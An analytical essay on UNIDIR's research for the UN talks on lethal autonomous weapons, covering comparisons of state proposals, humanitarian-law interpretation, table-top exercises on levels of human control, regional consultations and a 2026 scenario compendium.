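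The comparison quotes China's five-part test in full under the theme of prohibitions. Under the theme of human control, it mentions only one part, the absence of human intervention, next to other states' bans. This makes China's position look stricter than it is. Sorting text by theme can separate conditions that a government meant to apply together.

States also differed over which acts to prohibit. The Elements and the Principles and Good Practices dealt with development and use, while the Roadmap and Protocol VI also covered production, possession and transfer. A ban on use alone would let a state stockpile the weapons and decide in wartime whether to respect the ban.

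The researchers found highly similar wording on reducing risks, partly because much of it came from the Guiding Principles.

The first version ended with questions for the July session, such as which criteria would justify banning a weapon in all circumstances. The session did not settle them. States stripped the final report of its substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The 2023 update has no list of questions.

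### The 2025 paper on IHL

*The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), written for UNIDIR by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska, examines what states and experts think IHL requires. It draws on states' public statements, academic work and reports published outside academic journals, according to UNIDIR's launch notice, *The application of international humanitarian law* (2025). It covers the measures that states should take before an attack, the circumstances in which they may use LAWS, and accountability afterwards.

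UNIDIR's summary gives four main findings. Everyone in the discussion accepts that IHL applies, but their views differ in form and content and remain hard to compare. Some IHL rules have received little attention. When states and experts propose measures to protect civilians, they often do not say whether an IHL rule requires those measures.

The last finding is probably the most useful, and the rule on precautions in attack illustrates it well. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025), which belongs to the same UNIDIR project and draws on consultations with officials, explains that those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty applies both before and during the attack, which matters for a weapon that finds its target only after launch.

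The proposals of 2021 and 2022 show how much the duty to take feasible precautions is open to interpretation. The Principles and Good Practices define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United Kingdom added that a machine may help people carry out the duty but cannot take it over. France and Germany wanted communication links and a way to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible". A government could accept all these proposals and still think that a commander may switch off the link to avoid detection.

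States also disagreed about the legal status of limits on time and area. The Signpost Paper called for such limits as rules, while the US-led group listed them among possible ways to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". According to *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022), Article 36 argued in June 2022 that the limits should be legal rules. The United States replied that reducing accidents was a practical problem and that states should study good practices.

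If the rule on precautions already requires a time limit whenever one is feasible, a commander who omits a feasible limit is breaking the law today, and a treaty would only make the duty explicit. Otherwise, the limit binds nobody until states agree on a new rule. A government that proposes time limits without naming a legal basis can avoid saying which view it holds. That will be harder under the November 2026 mandate, because the GGE must now spell out what IHL requires.

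### Neutrality and its costs

Neither study recommends a policy. Anand and Puscas state that they make no "value judgement" on any proposal, and Goussac and Pacholska summarise other people's views. Other organisations that do similar work take positions of their own. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that looser constraints on where and against what states use these weapons could erode existing legal limits. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) also compares states' views, but it was designed to find agreement and was therefore likely to find some.

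There is a strong case for UNIDIR to compare the proposals neutrally, because any party to the talks can block a decision. Varella and Pytlak report that in June 2022 China and the Philippines insisted that the chair's paper treat all proposals in a balanced way, and that the Philippines would not accept a method based on only one of them. The United States was unhappy that so many delegations did not want its text to take precedence. If UNIDIR had ranked the proposals, the governments at the bottom would have had a reason to dismiss its whole paper. A neutral comparison also helps small delegations, which may not have the staff to read every submission closely.

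UNIDIR's comparison treats a paper by one state much the same as a paper by 23. One objection is that this hides how much support each proposal has. Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that proposals for a binding instrument represented the majority view but were repeatedly blocked. Equal treatment still seems reasonable, since the comparison lists the sponsors and, under the consensus rule, one state can block a proposal that 23 support.

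A bigger problem is that Anand and Puscas do not challenge states' factual claims. Russia asserted in its working paper that autonomous weapons are immune to prejudice, and the researchers report this without comment in the section on potential benefits. They added that theme for the update and cite only Russia and China for it. UNIDIR had itself published a study of algorithmic bias, and they could have pointed delegates to it without taking a side on a ban.

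The funding is also a little awkward. New Zealand and Switzerland sponsored the roundtable and the resource paper, and both also sponsored the Signpost Paper. The United Kingdom funded Afina's report, and participants in the consultations behind it discussed the Montreux Document on private military companies and the Tallinn Manual on cyberwarfare, two models the United Kingdom had suggested for its IHL manual. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the researchers favoured their sponsors' texts, and the annex would make such bias fairly easy to detect. Still, a project on how existing law applies is convenient for a government that considers that law sufficient.

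Even a neutral comparison of states' proposals is limited to what governments choose to make public, which may reveal little about how their forces use their weapons or what compromise they would accept. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* offers scenarios as a way for states to compare their readings of the law without disclosing sensitive information.

### Use in the talks

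There is little evidence that chairs or delegations used either study. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) listed UNIDIR among its participants, which shows only that it attended. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*, the GGE's report distinguished binding instruments, a non-binding instrument and clarification of existing obligations. UNIDIR's comparison recorded similar differences, but the GGE could have learned of them from the sponsors, who had stated their own aims. In Acheson's account of the opening day in July 2022, delegates questioned each other about the proposals and Stop Killer Robots presented its own list of common ground, but the account does not mention UNIDIR's.

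The chair's later draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), combines some of the competing positions. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", using both "judgement", the word the US-led group preferred, and "control", the word most other sponsors used. It also extends the restrictions to manufacturing, stockpiling and transfer. A chair could have used UNIDIR's tables to find such a compromise, but could just as well have found it by listening to the delegations for years.

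UNIDIR launched the 2025 paper to an audience of delegates at a side event on 7 March, during a GGE session, and announced speakers from the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore. Those four countries had hosted the project's consultations, so their presence on the programme is better evidence that they cooperated with UNIDIR than that they used the paper.

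## Exercises, consultations and scenarios

From 2020, UNIDIR also asked officers, engineers, lawyers and officials how much human control particular attacks would need. This work draws on their judgement, so its value depends on who took part and what UNIDIR asked them.

### The iceberg

The final moments of an attack are the most visible, but by then people have already made most of the decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, illustrated this with an iceberg. The infographic places political decisions at the base and the attack itself at the tip, and lists the relevant legal duties beside each step. UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition, sets out the levels in full:

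- Political leaders decide that military action is necessary and set its aims.
- Strategic commanders turn those aims into military objectives, set the rules of engagement and list the types of target that forces may attack.
- Operational commanders vet and approve individual targets, choose weapons and estimate the damage to civilians.
- Tactical planners work out the details, including the timing, the movements of civilians and what to do if communications fail.
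- Tactical units find, track and attack the target, then assess the result.

One of the strategic decisions is the number of civilian casualties above which a commander must seek approval from a higher level. This threshold determines who must approve an attack. It is easily confused with proportionality, the IHL rule that prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whoever approves them.

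The iceberg usefully corrects the idea that human control consists of someone pressing a button, but both sides of the debate can use it. A government that opposes new rules can say that people control an attack at many points before they launch a weapon. A government that wants a treaty can reply that those people vetted the targets they knew about, but nobody vetted a vehicle the weapon found an hour after launch.

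The reply seems right for weapons that search for their own targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish deliberate targeting, which leaves time for thorough analysis, from dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue targets they identified too late for the full process. A weapon that searches a wide area has more freedom and is closer to the dynamic kind, so the earlier decisions provide less reassurance about its use.

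The framework also leaves out self-defence and direct clashes between troops, so it does not cover ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx. UNIDIR acknowledges that some of the terms come from Western military doctrine, but considers the underlying ideas more widely applicable. The infographic describes how decisions should work when armed forces follow their own rules, not whether they follow them in practice.

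### Six exercises, four attacks

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR ran six regional table-top exercises, in which participants discuss a fictional military problem without moving real forces. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports that 198 experts from 75 countries took part. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the rest as independent experts.

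The exercises used the iceberg, but after a pilot the organisers focused on its tip to give participants time for detailed discussion. They divided the tip into five steps. First, the system finds the target. Second, it fixes and tracks the target, which includes confirming its identity. The third step, "target", consists of final checks on risk, the rules of engagement and the law. The system then engages the target, and finally a person or machine assesses the result.

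For each step, participants chose one of four levels of control:

- **Full direct control:** the operator carries out the step and the system has no autonomy.
- **In the loop:** the system does the work, but a person must approve specific actions.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Off the loop:** the system acts without supervision or intervention.

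They first did this in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known, and how much risk there was to civilians and civilian buildings.

Participants were to choose the "most suitable" level of control, but each profession judged suitability differently. Engineers considered what was technically feasible, officers considered what would bring a military advantage, and lawyers considered what the law would allow. A lawyer who chose tighter control than an officer did not necessarily disagree with the officer, who might find supervision inconvenient but still accept that the law requires it.

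The table summarises the tendencies that Persi Paoli and colleagues describe. They do not break down the results for "engage" by profession.

| Step | Technical experts | Military experts | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | On or off the loop | On or off the loop | In the loop where civilians were at higher risk |
| Target, higher risk to civilians | Open to in the loop | Open to in the loop | More often full direct control |
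| Target, lower risk to civilians | Open to looser control | Open to looser control | Open to looser control |
| Engage | Strictest control in most scenarios | Strictest control in most scenarios | Strictest control in most scenarios |
| Assess | Full direct control or in the loop | In, on or off the loop | Full direct control or in the loop |

### An easy case that divided the experts

If the target were a radar station at a known location in open country, with no civilians nearby, most participants would probably let the system find it by itself. Technical and military experts also tended to accept little or no supervision while the system confirmed the target's identity and tracked it. Lawyers wanted a person to approve actions at this stage mainly when civilians were in danger.

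At the "target" step, participants from all three professions were willing to loosen control when the risk to civilians was low. Someone might still need to check that no repair crew had arrived, but participants did not insist that an operator do all the checking.

They were more divided on the "engage" step. Even with a known location and little or no risk to civilians, they split almost evenly across all four levels of control. This suggests that about a quarter would have let the system fire unsupervised and another quarter would have left the decision to fire entirely to humans.

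So removing the danger to civilians did not end the disagreement. Some participants may have objected in principle to letting a machine fire, or may not have trusted it to recognise the radar. They may also have understood the step differently. An aircraft can find a target before it releases a missile, but a loitering munition is itself the warhead, so its operator launches it before the search begins. Someone picturing the munition could believe that a person had already decided to fire.

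Opinions varied most on the "assess" step, which is easy to overlook because it comes after the weapon has fired. A mistaken assessment can lead to a second, unnecessary attack.

### A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems that carry out every step without human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". The findings they report are more cautious than that conclusion. Participants did not reach consensus, and few chose either full autonomy or full direct control across all the steps. There was no scenario with a clear case for prohibiting or permitting every degree of autonomy throughout. The scores were meant to start a discussion, not to provide data for statistical analysis.

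The conclusion about legality reflects the legal experts' opinions, and a panel cannot settle a question on which states disagree. The conclusion about military desirability rests on four land scenarios that were not meant to be representative. Officers might reach a different view if they considered, for example, a submarine drone that cannot communicate with its operator.

Feasibility depends on what counts as human control. The Harpy already finds and attacks radars on its own, although it destroys itself in the attack and cannot assess the result. If launching it counts as human control, the conclusion applies to almost no weapon an army would want. If launching does not count, most of what was judged infeasible was already possible in 2021.

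Good evidence supports the more modest claim that most participants wanted people to stay involved at some point in these four attacks. The report also concludes that autonomy in selected steps might be acceptable depending on the circumstances. This is reasonable, but so broad that few governments would need to change their position to accept it.

The most useful disagreement was about communications. Legal experts were willing to consider having a person approve or veto the system's actions, but they assumed the operator could always contact the weapon. Some military experts valued autonomy because it lets a weapon operate when the enemy jams the link, while others pointed out that a commander would then lose track of it.

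Military experts also said armed forces have no incentive to use weapons they do not understand or cannot constrain. This is plausible for a well-run army with alternatives, but less so for one that is losing. Several technical experts were less confident and thought reckless actors might put unreliable AI into critical roles for a military advantage.

The report lists 71 participating countries, although its text gives the number as 75. The discrepancy does not affect the findings much, but the list omits China, which wanted only a very narrow ban, and Israel, which makes the Harpy. Either could be among the four missing names, though nothing in the report indicates this. Russia, India and the United States are listed, but even for listed countries, one expert's participation is no evidence that the government shared that expert's view.

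The exercises also left out software that helps commanders choose targets. This kept the discussion manageable, but such software can influence the less visible human decisions about using force. Participants also assumed that technology would improve only gradually over the following five to ten years. AI in general has since improved faster than that, but the exercises' questions about responsibility and lost communications do not depend on the assumption.

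### Four regional consultations

UNIDIR returned to scenarios in its project on IHL. According to Afina, it held in-person consultations for four regions:

| Region | Place | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | The Hague | 26–27 November 2024 | Dutch foreign ministry |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brasília | 11–12 December 2024 | Brazilian foreign ministry |
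| Africa | Pretoria | 4–5 February 2025 | South African foreign ministry |
| Asia-Pacific | Singapore | 11–13 February 2025 | Singaporean defence ministry |

The participants were mostly government experts in law, policy and defence, with a few scholars. Some came from states outside the CCW, which have less opportunity to take part in the Geneva talks. Eastern Europe and the Middle East had no consultation of their own, though UNIDIR also held bilateral meetings.

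The consultations followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not say who said it. Officials could therefore speak more freely, but readers cannot tell how many of them held a given opinion. Afina also does not say which views came from which region, so readers cannot tell how the African and Asian consultations differed, for example.

Participants wanted training data that reflected the place where armed forces would use the system. In some regions, for example, herders carry guns to protect their livestock, and a weapon trained to treat an armed person in civilian clothes as a fighter might kill them. Local knowledge also matters when judging the harm from destroying a bridge, which depends on whether people nearby have another way to travel. Participants also discussed piracy, insurgency and organised crime, which have received less attention than wars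 between states.

The officials still disagreed in this smaller group about whether LAWS are unlawful by nature. Some thought that no such weapon could comply with IHL, while others repeated arguments from the GGE for relying on existing law or reaffirming its prohibitions in a treaty.

They found it easier to discuss practical measures. Afina lists suggestions such as:

- writing IHL requirements into procurement contracts
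- setting limits on time and area before an attack, for example through geofencing
- giving commanders a way to suspend or cancel an attack if circumstances change
- keeping records of who authorised what, so that investigators can trace a decision
- taking a system out of use while investigators examine a suspected breach

Governments can adopt most of these measures without agreeing on a treaty. Supporters of a treaty were willing to discuss them, as long as doing so did not undermine their wider aims. Without that condition, a government might cite its voluntary measures as a reason not to accept binding ones. Many states also said they lacked the money, experts or staff to review new weapons properly, so a list of good practices would not be enough for them.

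No participant in any of the four consultations discussed how IHL's requirements for the side under attack apply to LAWS. That side must protect civilians too, for instance by keeping military objectives away from populated areas where feasible. Participants also left open how much a commander must know about a system before using it, whether to discuss LAWS separately from other military AI, and whether to choose a general document with wide support or a detailed one that fewer states would accept.

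At the side event on 7 March 2025, three weeks after the Singapore meeting, UNIDIR presented insights from the consultations. It had invited industry and campaign groups as well as delegations.

### Forty-three scenarios and no answers

Participants in every consultation valued the scenario exercises, and diplomats particularly liked hearing from military officers. UNIDIR then developed the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, which governments could use by themselves. Its 43 scenarios cover a much wider range of situations than the four used in 2020 and 2021. Fifteen are set on land, 15 at sea and 13 in the air. Twenty-nine take place in a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, and the other 14 in a later conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

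UNIDIR consulted military, technical, legal and academic experts between September 2025 and January 2026. They first listed types of military operation, whether or not anyone expected to use LAWS in them, and then developed the scenarios. This order helped them avoid designing scenarios to suit a particular weapon. Each scenario describes a mission and possible uses of LAWS, followed by circumstances that players can change and questions about IHL.

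In one scenario, Beta has set up a command post inside the Kappa Dam. Beta's troops occupy the maintenance buildings, and a mobile anti-aircraft missile system stands on top of the dam. Civilian workers are still there to keep the dam running. Alpha wants to destroy the defences so that its special forces can attack the command post, but any strike near the dam needs prior authorisation.

In the scenario, Alpha considers sending an autonomous weapon to destroy the missile system. Under favourable conditions, the launcher is away from critical parts of the dam and Alpha knows where the workers are. Players can then make the scenario harder by moving the launcher close to the spillway gates and having reflections from the concrete distort the weapon's sensor readings.

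The weapon may still correctly identify the launcher as a military target, but if it recognises only launchers, it would attack even if the strike could breach the dam. Two further questions in the compendium are whether the weapon can recognise parts of the dam whose destruction would cause a flood, and whether the proportionality judgement would still be valid immediately before the strike.

Now suppose Beta jams the communications link. Alpha authorised the strike before the launcher moved, and the operator can no longer ask for a new decision. One government might conclude that the weapon must abort whenever its target moves or it loses contact. Another might accept an attack anywhere inside a safe area that engineers marked out beforehand. Either answer is much more specific than a promise to maintain "context-appropriate" control, and could become a requirement for the weapon's design.

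The compendium does not say which answer is correct. It leaves out weapon specifications, national doctrine and detailed rules of engagement so that users can add their own. It asks users to record any changes they make, because two governments cannot compare their answers if one has moved the civilians in the scenario to safety without saying so.

In these exercises, people who think that LAWS should not exist at all can argue successfully against using them in a particular scenario, but would have to make the case for a general ban elsewhere. Facilitators are supposed to steer participants away from general political debate about autonomous weapons, and the task in each exercise is to select a way to use one. The compendium states that including a use does not endorse it, and players can answer its questions by concluding that a conventional weapon would be more reliable.

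UNIDIR announced the compendium on 3 July 2026, two months before the GGE adopted its final report. This left governments little time to run exercises and bring the results to Geneva. UNIDIR planned briefings, training, workshops in individual countries and a digital version. The compendium may be more useful for the mandate of November 2026, under which the GGE must specify how states should implement IHL, but governments would have to share at least some of their answers, which the format does not require.
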